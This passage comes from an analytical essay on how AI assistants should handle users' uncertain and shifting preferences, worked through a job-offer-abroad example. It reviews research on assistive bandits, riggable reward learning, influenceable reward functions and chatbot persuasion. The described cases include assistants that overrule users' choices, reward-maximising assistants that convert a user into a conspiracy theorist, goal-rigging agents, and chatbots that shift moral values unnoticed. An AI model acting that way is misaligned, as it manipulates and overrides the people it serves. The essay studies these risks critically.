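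Attanasi and Montesano find it more plausible that bigger trials teach more, because cutting down a few trees reveals little about whether a species will die out. In their model, the chance of learning the truth in time rises in proportion to the share of the land developed. Suppose a planner would otherwise clear everything and can learn only by clearing. If they clear a share d, the chance of news is proportional to d, but only the remaining 1 − d can be saved if the news favors preservation. The product d(1 − d) is greatest at one half. Leaving land undeveloped also gives up some income today, so the planner should clear somewhat more than half, or everything if that income is large enough.

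Attanasi and Montesano call the gain from this extra source of information the *testing value*, as opposed to the *waiting value* of information that arrives by itself. They point out that testing can lead to more conservation as well as less. A planner who would have waited may start clearing to learn, but one who would have cleared everything has a reason to stop partway.

### A move with a way back

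So far we have assumed that the user either moves permanently or doesn't move. Suppose instead that they can come home after a month abroad, at a total loss of 1, and that by then they will know whether they love it. Half the time they stay abroad and get 8, and the other half they return and get −1, for an average of 3.5.

| When the truth comes out | Accept for good | Accept, with a way back | Hold for a month, then decide for good |
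|---|---|---|---|
| Within the month, wherever the user is | 2 | 3.5 | 3 |
| Within the month, but only if the user is abroad | 2 | 3.5 | 1 |
| Too late to matter | 2 | 2 | 1 |

A reversible trial therefore lets the user learn before committing, as waiting was supposed to, and in this example it has a better outcome. If the news is bad, the user loses 1 under either plan. If it is good, the user gets 8 after a month abroad, compared with 7 after a month of waiting.

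When the user can learn only by living abroad, the value of learning also shifts from holding to going with a way back. Holding is worth 1 with or without the prospect of news, so its quasi-option value is zero. Going with a way back is worth 2 if the user will learn nothing and 3.5 if they will learn the truth, a difference of 1.5.

Being able to return can make a move worth trying even when the user is unlikely to enjoy it. If the user has a one-in-five chance of loving life abroad, a permanent move is worth 0.2 × 8 − 0.8 × 4 = −1.6, so they should decline. If they can return, going is worth 0.2 × 8 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. A permanent move is worthwhile only if the chance of loving it is above one third, while a trial is worthwhile if the chance is above one ninth. If the user's chance is between those figures and they can return, an assistant that declined on their behalf because they would probably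 hate it would be making the mistake that the concept of quasi-option value is meant to prevent.

These figures assume that the user can judge correctly after a month abroad. They might be too homesick or too excited in the first few weeks to do so. If their impression after a month is right nine times in ten, going with a way back is worth 2.9. If it is right only three times in four, the figure falls to 2 and the way back adds nothing, because after a bad month staying on would be worth −1 on average, the same as going home. Such a user needs a longer trial, but coming home after a year will probably involve a larger loss than coming home after a month. If living abroad changes what they care about, they may also come home to a life that no longer suits them.

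### Assisting someone who is still learning

The economists' planner learns and chooses alone. In the assistive multi-armed bandit, Chan and colleagues split these roles between two parties. A multi-armed bandit is a standard problem in which someone repeatedly chooses among slot machines without knowing how well each one pays. In the assistive version, each round has three steps:

1. The user asks for one of the options, based on how each has turned out so far.
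2. The assistant sees the request and picks an option, which may be a different one.
3. The user experiences the result. The assistant sees which option it picked but not how much the user liked it.

Chan and colleagues measure failure by *regret*, the total shortfall compared with always picking the best option:

R(T) = Σ over rounds t up to T of (μ* − μ of the option picked in round t)

where μ is an option's average reward and μ* is the highest of these averages.

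If the user knows what they like and only sometimes slips, the assistant can pick whatever they have requested most. Chan and colleagues prove that the expected regret then stays below a fixed limit, however long they interact. Someone learning alone can't do as well, because in an ordinary bandit problem every strategy has some cases where regret grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds.

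The same assistant can get stuck on the worse option when the user is still learning. Chan and colleagues prove this for a choice between a familiar option and a new one. If the first tries of the new option happen to go badly, the user returns to the familiar one, and no later result corrects their impression. The average loss per round then never shrinks to zero.

A user like this could also get stuck without an assistant, so the proof doesn't show that the assistant made things worse. But an assistant could make things worse for a user who occasionally asks for something new to see what it is like. If it mistakes these requests for errors, it will overrule them, and the user will lose the only experiments they were making.

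The simulations support this worry. Chan and colleagues used four options, each paying 1 or 0 with an unknown probability, over 50 rounds. One simulated user asked for the best-looking option 90% of the time and for a random one otherwise. An assistant trained to expect this kind of learner raised the total reward by 2.13, but one trained to expect someone who already knew the best option lowered it by 3.95. Three of the four simulated learners with room for improvement did worse with that second assistant than with no help.

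A better assistant tries things on the user's behalf. Chan and colleagues prove that if the user most often requests the option with the best average so far, the assistant can ensure that the two eventually settle on the best one. It has to keep trying every option, though less and less often, and otherwise pick the user's most frequent request. In another version of the game, the assistant chose each round between acting and letting the user act. The trained assistant began by picking all the options about equally often, so that the user could experience them. It then watched the user choose, and finally picked what it took to be the user's favourite. An assistant trained for a user who already knew their tastes skipped the first stage.

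The users who learn best alone aren't always the easiest to help. A user who repeats an option after a good result and switches at random after a bad one does poorly alone, because they abandon good options after one bad result. But an assistant can tell from each request exactly how the last round went. With the right assistant, such a user can in theory do as well as the best possible learner, and in the simulations their regret was 3.5, against 3.2 for the best unassisted learner. Across the different users, the more their first five requests revealed about the best option, the lower their regret with assistance (a correlation of −0.82). An assistant that arranges a trial month abroad should therefore ask how each week went, not just whether the user wants to stay.

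All of these users were simulated, and every option was still available in the next round whatever the assistant had picked. Choosing lunch is much like this, so an assistant that sometimes ordered an unfamiliar dish might help its user. Moving abroad for a job is much harder to undo, and an assistant should not accept one on the user's behalf just so they can find out what it is like. It can suggest a trial but should leave the user to decide whether to take it.

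Seven years later, Chan still thought the central idea was right, since people often have to experience something to know whether they like it. But Chan thought the setting might have been too simple to be interesting, and that a small study with real people would have improved the paper. By training neural networks on simulated users, the researchers had avoided the question of how to build the idea into a practical system. Almost nobody in AI safety has built on the work. Chan's main explanation is that assistance games never caught on. By 2022, developers usually trained a model of human preferences and optimised an AI system against it, without explicitly considering that people might be unsure of their own preferences.

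### What people leave untried

An assistant would have less need to suggest trials if people tried enough things on their own. In *Preference Discovery*, Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig examined which things people try and which they never try. Real tastes differ between people and are hard to observe, so the researchers gave their 646 online participants artificial ones. Over 10 or 20 rounds, participants spent a small budget on bread, which was always worth 65 points, and on invented fruits worth between 50 and 80. They saw only a guess at each fruit's value, which could be off by up to 25 points in some versions and 49 in others, until they bought one unit and learned the true value for the rest of the game. Participants earned an average of $4.80 from their points.

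Trying a fruit that looks worth 60 points gives up an expected 5 points compared with buying bread. If the fruit turns out to be worth 75, it beats bread by 10 points every time it is available again. Trying it is therefore worth considering in the first round, but not in the last, when the user has no later rounds in which to use what they learn.

Participants learned most but not all of the values. They tried fewer new fruits as the game went on, and their losses from not knowing the rest fell but levelled off above zero. They were more likely to miss fruits that were rarely available, looked poor at first or appeared beside attractive alternatives. Those with smaller budgets or shorter games also missed more. Leaving some fruits untried was sensible, since participants would have lost too many points by trying them all.

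The remaining mistakes were mostly underestimates, so participants became too pessimistic on average about the fruits' values. Someone who overrates a fruit buys it and finds out, but someone who underrates it doesn't buy it and so never discovers the mistake. An assistant can't expect its user's later requests to correct such underestimates. It also can't take consistent choices as a sign that the user knows their own tastes, because anyone who stops trying new things will start to look consistent.

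Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2025) reach similar conclusions mathematically in *A Theory of Preference Discovery*. They add that people are less likely to learn whether they like things that are expensive or that they have to buy in large quantities, and that impatient and risk-averse people learn less. Emigration is expensive, opportunities for it are rare, and it usually requires a large commitment all at once, which a trial month makes smaller.

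An experiment with real tastes had less tidy results. In *Learning by consuming in the lab* (Lévy-Garboua, Owen and colleagues, 2026), 140 people chose a style of music 50 times, each time listening to a one-minute sample and rating it. About half chose among familiar styles, such as pop and classical, and the rest chose among traditional music from four parts of the world. Both groups explored most in roughly the first 12 rounds. Over the whole experiment, participants didn't choose the style they could expect to enjoy most 44.7% of the time when the styles were familiar and 61.5% when they weren't.

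People who explored the most familiar music enjoyed the session more, because variety kept them from getting tired of their favourites. Exploring unfamiliar music brought no overall benefit, since the heaviest explorers also listened to more that they disliked. Ratings fell in the second half in both groups as people grew tired of what they were hearing. An assistant that saw only a falling rating might mistake its user's boredom for a newly discovered dislike.

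Neither experiment shows how much an assistant should encourage people to try things that matter more than fruit points or a minute of music. *Preference Discovery* does give a reason to mention options the user has dismissed without trying, especially if trying them would take little time, money or effort and the user would have many later chances to benefit.

### Postponing, trying and going back

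In Kreps's model, people learn their tastes between choosing a menu and choosing from it, whatever they do in the meantime. In *Learning the Krepsian state* (Piermont, Takeoka and Teper, 2016), people learn what they prefer by consuming different things, though some uncertainty may remain. Choosing what to consume therefore also means choosing what to find out. If the job offer works like this, a user who spends the month at home does no better with a menu of moving and staying than with moving alone, because they don't learn which they would like just by having both options.

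*Preference discovery and experimentation* (2017) uses a similar idea to identify when someone is experimenting. In its example, Alice prefers the first of two options today if she will walk to her new job tomorrow regardless. If she will choose between the two options tomorrow, she prefers the second today. She gives up some enjoyment now for information she can use tomorrow. Without that later choice, the information would be worthless to her, just as a month abroad can't improve the decision of a user who has no way to come home.

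The options an assistant should protect therefore depend on how the user will learn. A user who will learn the truth at home needs more time, while one who has to live abroad to learn it needs a way back. Having a way back raises the value of accepting from 2 to 3.5, so it is worth giving up as much as 1.5 to secure one, perhaps by keeping the lease on their flat or by taking unpaid leave from their present job instead of resigning.

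The user also needs the chance to try, which they lose if the assistant declines the offer or lets it lapse. Protecting that chance can even be a reason to postpone. Suppose the user's present employer needs a month to approve leave, and without leave the user could not return. Holding the offer for that month is worth 3.5 − 1 = 2.5, which is better than accepting for good today, although the user will learn nothing about their tastes from waiting. A visit can also make the month worthwhile. If a fortnight in the city during that month would give the user the right answer nine times in ten, holding the offer is worth 2.4 even if the move is permanent.

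## When the assistant helps shape what the user comes to want

An assistant that arranges a visit, chooses which flats to show and suggests people to talk to may influence the view the user holds at the end of the month. Waiting has quasi-option value only if that view provides new information. If the assistant's framing or selection of options produced the view, it may reflect only what the assistant did.

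For a user with a settled preference, we can work out how much influence makes waiting pointless. Suppose the user, if left alone, would discover during the month whether they would like living abroad, but the assistant keeps showing them beautiful flats. This persuades a share m of the users who would be unhappy abroad to say yes, while those who would love it say yes as before. Holding the offer is then worth ½ × 8 − ½ × m × 4 − 1, or 3 − 2m. Accepting at once is worth 2, so the assistant should wait only if it would sway fewer than half of the users who ought to stay. The limit is lower for discouragement. If gloomy stories put off a share m of the users who would love living abroad, holding is worth 3 − 4m, and the limit falls to a quarter.

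Suppose instead that the assistant treated the user's final view as the truth. If its flats raised the chance of a +8 view from 50% to 90%, it would value holding the offer open at 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 0 − 1 = 6.2. It would be counting its own persuasion as a gain from waiting, so the more persuasive it was, the more it would favour waiting.

### Learning an answer or choosing it

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines the difference formally. In its example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and adopts whichever goal the parent names. Banking is easier, so it would bring the child a reward of 10, compared with 1 for medicine.

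If the parents are certain to agree, asking either of them reveals something that was already true. Armstrong and colleagues call this process *uninfluenceable*, because the goal depends only on the environment. But if the child knows their mother will say banker and their father will say doctor, they choose the career by choosing whom to ask. That makes the process *riggable*, and a child who wants a high reward will ask their mother.

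In an intermediate case, each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other. The child then can't steer the result on average, so the process is *unriggable*, but the choice of parent can still change the answer. Armstrong and colleagues use a game of chess to show why this matters. A coin toss determines whether an agent plays white or black, and its goal is to win with that colour. Before the toss, the agent can swap the goals, so that it scores by losing. Each goal still has a probability of one half, but the agent will swap them because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

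Like the reflection condition, unriggability can hold when nobody learns anything about the user. For example, an assistant might toss a coin to decide whether to introduce the user to contented or homesick emigrants, and the user might adopt the view of whomever they meet. The user's expected valuation of moving is 2 before the meeting and still averages 2 afterward, and the formula still gives holding a value of 3, even though the user's answer reveals only how the coin landed.

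### Preferences as part of the state

The standard assistance game and the learning guarantees of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues both assume that the assistant can't change the user's preferences. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) instead makes the user's reward function part of the state, so the assistant's actions can change it.

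The state consists of the outside world, s, and the user's "cognitive state", θ, which includes anything that affects how they evaluate things, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. When the assistant takes action a, both may change, with probabilities T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a). Each θ has its own reward function R_θ(s, a, s′), so the same event can have several scores, including scores from cognitive states the user isn't in at the time. The model doesn't specify which score should count.

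In one example, an assistant can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist for the next step, while doing nothing returns him to his natural state. His evaluations are:

| Bob's state of mind | Assistant does nothing | Assistant shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | +10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy theorist | −100 | +100 |

Bob starts in his natural state. Doing nothing for three steps scores 30. If we score each step by Bob's view at the time, showing him conspiracy theories throughout scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. An assistant that maximises this total will convert him, even though he objects at first. The same plan scores 300 by his final view and −300 by his initial view.

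Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives, and match several of them to existing training methods. The matches are approximate.

| Whose view determines the score | Similar training method | What happens to Bob |
|---|---|---|
| The user's at each moment | Recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time | The assistant converts him if it plans at least three steps ahead |
| The user's at the end | Training language models on people's ratings of finished responses | The assistant converts him, even in a single step |
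| The user's at the start | Learning a reward model once, then optimising it | The assistant leaves him alone, but would have kept him a conspiracy theorist if he had started as one |
| The user's now, ignoring all later steps | Recommender systems that maximise the next click | The assistant leaves him alone while he is in his natural state |

Giving the initial view full authority can harm the user too. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet although it wouldn't make him happy. An assistant that serves his initial view will encourage him to become one, and keep encouraging him after he comes to hate it. Similarly, if a user was keen to emigrate but is miserable abroad, the assistant could keep encouraging them to stay.

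Making assistants short-sighted is only a partial solution. It protects Bob, because the reward for converting him takes three steps to arrive. But a recommender system that considers only the next click is rewarded for serving clickbait, which attracts attention at first and later destroys trust. Longer planning brings back the incentive to change people. In a simplified setting with two reward functions and irreversible changes, Carroll and colleagues prove that an assistant that maximises the user's scores at each moment will change the user if the changed user would give higher scores in the long run and the assistant plans far enough ahead. Emigration can last for decades, so later high scores have plenty of time to outweigh an early objection.

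Carroll and colleagues also propose a cautious rule, under which the assistant may follow a plan only if it scores at least as well as doing nothing by every view the user could come to hold. Among the permitted plans, it should choose one that can't be improved by one view without getting worse by another. Doing nothing is always permitted, but each additional view the user might reach can rule out other plans. Showing Bob a conspiracy theory just once would score −80 over three steps by his natural view, compared with 30 for doing nothing, so the assistant has to leave him alone.

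That is a good result for Bob, but the same rule, which is meant to prevent harmful influence, could lose the user the job offer. If the offer lapses when the assistant does nothing, inaction is worth 0 by either of the user's possible views. Accepting is worth −4 by the unfavourable view, so the rule forbids it. Even a month's extension is worth −1 by that view, so the assistant couldn't ask for one, and the user would lose the option of taking the job.

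Carroll and colleagues argue that the structure of the problem may not show which view deserves authority. In one of their examples, Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch. She doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise, but once she has more energy she is in favour of being nudged. Her case has exactly the same rewards and possible changes as Bob's. Many people would approve of nudging Diana but not of converting Bob, yet any rule that considers only the rewards and possible changes must treat the two cases alike.

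### Limits on moving a user's preferences

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) starts from the view that influence on preferences is unavoidable and often harmless, so designers should govern it rather than try to eliminate it. The paper divides preferences into four layers: short-term wants (staying home tonight), practical goals (a higher salary), commitments that form part of someone's identity (being a loyal child), and abstract values (independence). All four layers change over time, and interaction with an assistant helps form them.

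The system tries to improve the user's well-being, which it can only estimate, subject to limits on how it may change the user. It should avoid prolonged conflict between the layers and avoid making the user's factual beliefs less accurate. The user should also still endorse what happened when they look back on it. A further condition limits the amount and speed of influence by comparing the system's policy π with a baseline policy π₀:

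Δ(t) = d( E[θₜ | π], E[θₜ | π₀] )

Here θₜ is the user's preference state at time t, and d measures distance. Δ(t) must stay below one limit at every step, and its sum over time must stay below another.

In the job offer example, let θ be the value the user places on moving. Without the assistant, they would be equally likely to end the month at +8 or −4, for an average of 2. If the assistant's choice of flats raises the chance of +8 to three quarters, the average rises to 5, so Δ is 3. But the assistant that tosses a coin and pushes the user accordingly has a Δ of 0, although it determines what every user ends up thinking. Carroll and colleagues' definition of influence compares full probability distributions instead of averages, but it would not count this as influence either.

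When estimates of the user's preferences are "uncertain, internally conflicted, or unstable", Kanwal and Tran want the system to protect the user's future options instead of committing to an objective that may be wrong. The system should give those options more weight as the estimates become less reliable. Of their conditions, this one is closest to quasi-option value.

This rule covers both the assistant's uncertainty and the user's. The assistant's estimate of what the user wants can be uncertain even if the user knows exactly. It can also be unreliable because the user is torn between a career and a parent, or because their values are still forming. The rule applies equally in all these cases, but not all of them give the assistant a reason to wait. A user who knows what they want can tell the assistant today, and one whose enthusiasm changes every week may be no easier to read after a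 month. The rule is a sensible default when the assistant can't tell which kind of user it has, but low confidence alone doesn't show that either of them will learn anything by waiting.

The assistant's confidence can also rise for a bad reason. If it shows the user beautiful flats for a month, the user may come to want to move and say so consistently. The assistant's estimate is then reliable, so the rule gives less weight to keeping options open, even though the assistant produced the preference. The experiments on coherent arbitrariness suggest that consistent answers don't rule out such influence. The limit on influence is supposed to prevent it, so the rule about options depends on that limit working.

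*Constructive Alignment* is a formal sketch with no experiments. Kanwal and Tran leave open how to represent the layers, how to measure distance, where to set the limits and which baseline to use.

### Do assistants change what people value?

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, ran an experiment that included a dilemma much like the job offer. They asked 200 American adults to advise people facing three real dilemmas, one of which was whether to accept a better-paid job in another city when a partner preferred their current city. Before advising on the second dilemma, 150 participants discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The researchers had instructed the models to help people think without recommending anything or promoting any values. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations. After each dilemma, participants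 rated from 1 to 6 how well various descriptions of what a person cares about fitted them.

Compared with the readers, people who had talked to a model shifted towards personal values and away from social ones by 0.31 to 0.43 points, or 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. Most of the shift came from people giving higher priority to self-enhancement, which covers achievement and power. Their concern for others hardly fell in absolute terms. The shift was similar for all three models, and about as large as those in earlier experiments designed to change people's values.

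The effect didn't last. After the next dilemma, which nobody discussed with an AI, the differences from the readers were between −0.06 and +0.08 points, and none was statistically significant. Rahman and colleagues found no sign that participants' values had come to point in the same direction or that their advice had become more alike. Later, however, people who had talked to a model varied less in how strongly they ranked some values above others.

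The conversations took a few minutes longer than reading the summary, so extra time to think could explain part of the shift. Participants were also advising strangers, and the study didn't score whether they recommended taking the job. Still, a user who talks through an offer with an assistant and then decides immediately may be deciding when the conversation's effect is strongest. That is a reason to ask the user again later. Sessions typically lasted about half an hour, so the study can't show how long to wait.

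Deliberate persuasion can have more lasting effects. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people rated moral scenarios, then discussed four of them with a chatbot instructed to change their judgements and four with a control chatbot. The persuasive conversations moved judgements by 0.74 to 1.58 standard deviations, towards either strictness or leniency. Two weeks later the effects were larger, at 1.04 to 2.07. The control conversations had no effect, and neither kind changed views about punishment. The sample is small, and a changed judgement about a scenario isn't necessarily a change in someone's general values, despite the paper's title.

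Repeated use might have effects that a single conversation doesn't. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people seek advice from a language model every day for five days. For some, the model remembered earlier conversations; for others, it had their answers to a survey; for the rest, it had no personal information. Several changes in how people interacted with AI came mainly from repeated exposure rather than personalisation. Five days of daily use is closer to ordinary use than a ten-minute conversation is, but a change in how someone relates to an AI system is different from a change in what they want from life.

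Many studies of AI persuasion measure beliefs or political attitudes instead of values. Rahman and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which conversations with a language model durably weakened belief in conspiracy theories, and a 2025 study that found lasting political persuasion. If an assistant correctly tells a user that rents abroad are lower than they thought, the move may appeal to them more even though their values haven't changed. If the conversation instead makes their career matter more to them relative to their partner, their values have changed rather than their beliefs about the move. Carroll and colleagues point out that current methods of learning rewards don't distinguish these two kinds of change, so an assistant could record a corrected belief as a new preference.

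An assistant can also change a user's confidence. Rahman and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Jingshu Li and others in which people's confidence in their own judgement moved towards the confidence an AI adviser expressed, and stayed there when they later made decisions alone. An assistant that sounds certain might therefore lead a user who has no idea to give a firm answer, without making the answer more accurate.

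People seem to be bad at noticing this influence. Participants in the moral judgement study were unaware that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and rated it as no more convincing than the control. Rahman and colleagues didn't ask whether people had noticed a change, but ratings of the models didn't predict whose values shifted. With 150 people in that analysis, a modest relationship could have gone undetected. Rahman and colleagues also cite a study of writing with a biased AI assistant, in which most participants were unaware of its influence and warnings didn't reduce the effect.

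### Everyone's preferences come from somewhere

A natural reply is that every preference forms under some influence. Parents, friends and advertisements all affect whether someone wants to live abroad, and people don't usually think this makes the wish worthless. Kanwal and Tran add that schools and public health campaigns shape preferences on purpose. An assistant that encourages a hesitant user to take language lessons could be helping them as a good teacher would.

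The reply is correct that influence alone doesn't discredit a preference. But the fact that a preference would deserve respect doesn't always give the assistant a reason to wait for it to form. If the assistant is certain that its encouragement will lead the user to value the move at +8, and could give the same encouragement after accepting, it would learn nothing by waiting the month.

An assistant may also have more control than a persuasive friend usually does. It may decide how long to hold the offer, choose what the user sees in the meantime and then interpret the answer. If its selection is biased, it can mistake the effect of that bias on the user for evidence that it was right. It may also advise millions of people. Rahman and colleagues found that three companies' models moved people in the same direction, which friends with different opinions would be less likely to do.

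### Tests of acceptable influence

The most obvious test is whether the user endorses the change on reflection. It allows for people learning from experience and being grateful for advice they once resisted. But in Kanwal and Tran's version, the user judges the change by their final preferences, which the influence may have produced, so Bob the conspiracy theorist would pass. Asking for approval beforehand avoids that problem, but it would rule out helping Diana and wouldn't protect people from initial wishes like Derek's.

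Another approach compares the user's later view with the one they would have formed without the assistant. This stops the assistant from taking credit for its own persuasion, but nobody can observe the same user's month both with and without the assistant. The comparison also treats the view formed without the assistant as the standard, even if the user would have spent that month listening to one frightened relative. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that this baseline is a poor guide when someone's existing path involves addiction or violence. They suggest that a human tutor might be the right comparison for an educational system, which is reasonable but requires a judgement about what good influence looks like.

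*DeliberationBench* (2026) uses public deliberation as the standard. Its experiment randomly assigns people to one of six models and one of twelve policy topics, with or without a discussion. It then compares changes in their attitudes with those in earlier deliberative polls, where members of the public discuss an issue before giving their opinions again. This standard has the advantage of allowing people to change their minds. However, a model could match a poll's average change while misleading some people, and no poll can establish how a particular user should weigh a job against their family.

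A test could also examine how the assistant influences the user. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) compares talking to a model with reading information cards, on questions of policy, finance and health. Both present one-sided information, so the comparison helps isolate what the conversation adds. The study calls its measure "persuasive efficacy" because a change in belief or behaviour could come from honest persuasion as well as manipulation. Requiring the assistant to be accurate would rule out lies, but it could still shape what a user wants without saying anything false, for example by showing them twenty beautiful flats.

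An experiment could help to show whether a user's later view gives new information about what they would like, though that is a narrower question than whether the assistant's influence was acceptable. Suppose developers randomly gave similar users either a cheerful or a gloomy selection of true information about living abroad, and 60% of the first group and 40% of the second ended up wanting to move. If half of each group would really love it, and the cheerful selection swayed people only towards moving and the gloomy one only against, then the cheerful selection swayed one in five of those who wouldn't love it, and the gloomy one swayed one in five of those who would. Holding the offer would then be worth 2.6 with the cheerful selection and 2.2 with the gloomy one, both still better than accepting at once. But this calculation assumes that the users already had settled preferences, which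 the selections could distort. If their values were still forming, the same percentages would show how much the selection mattered, but not which group had ended up with the right view.
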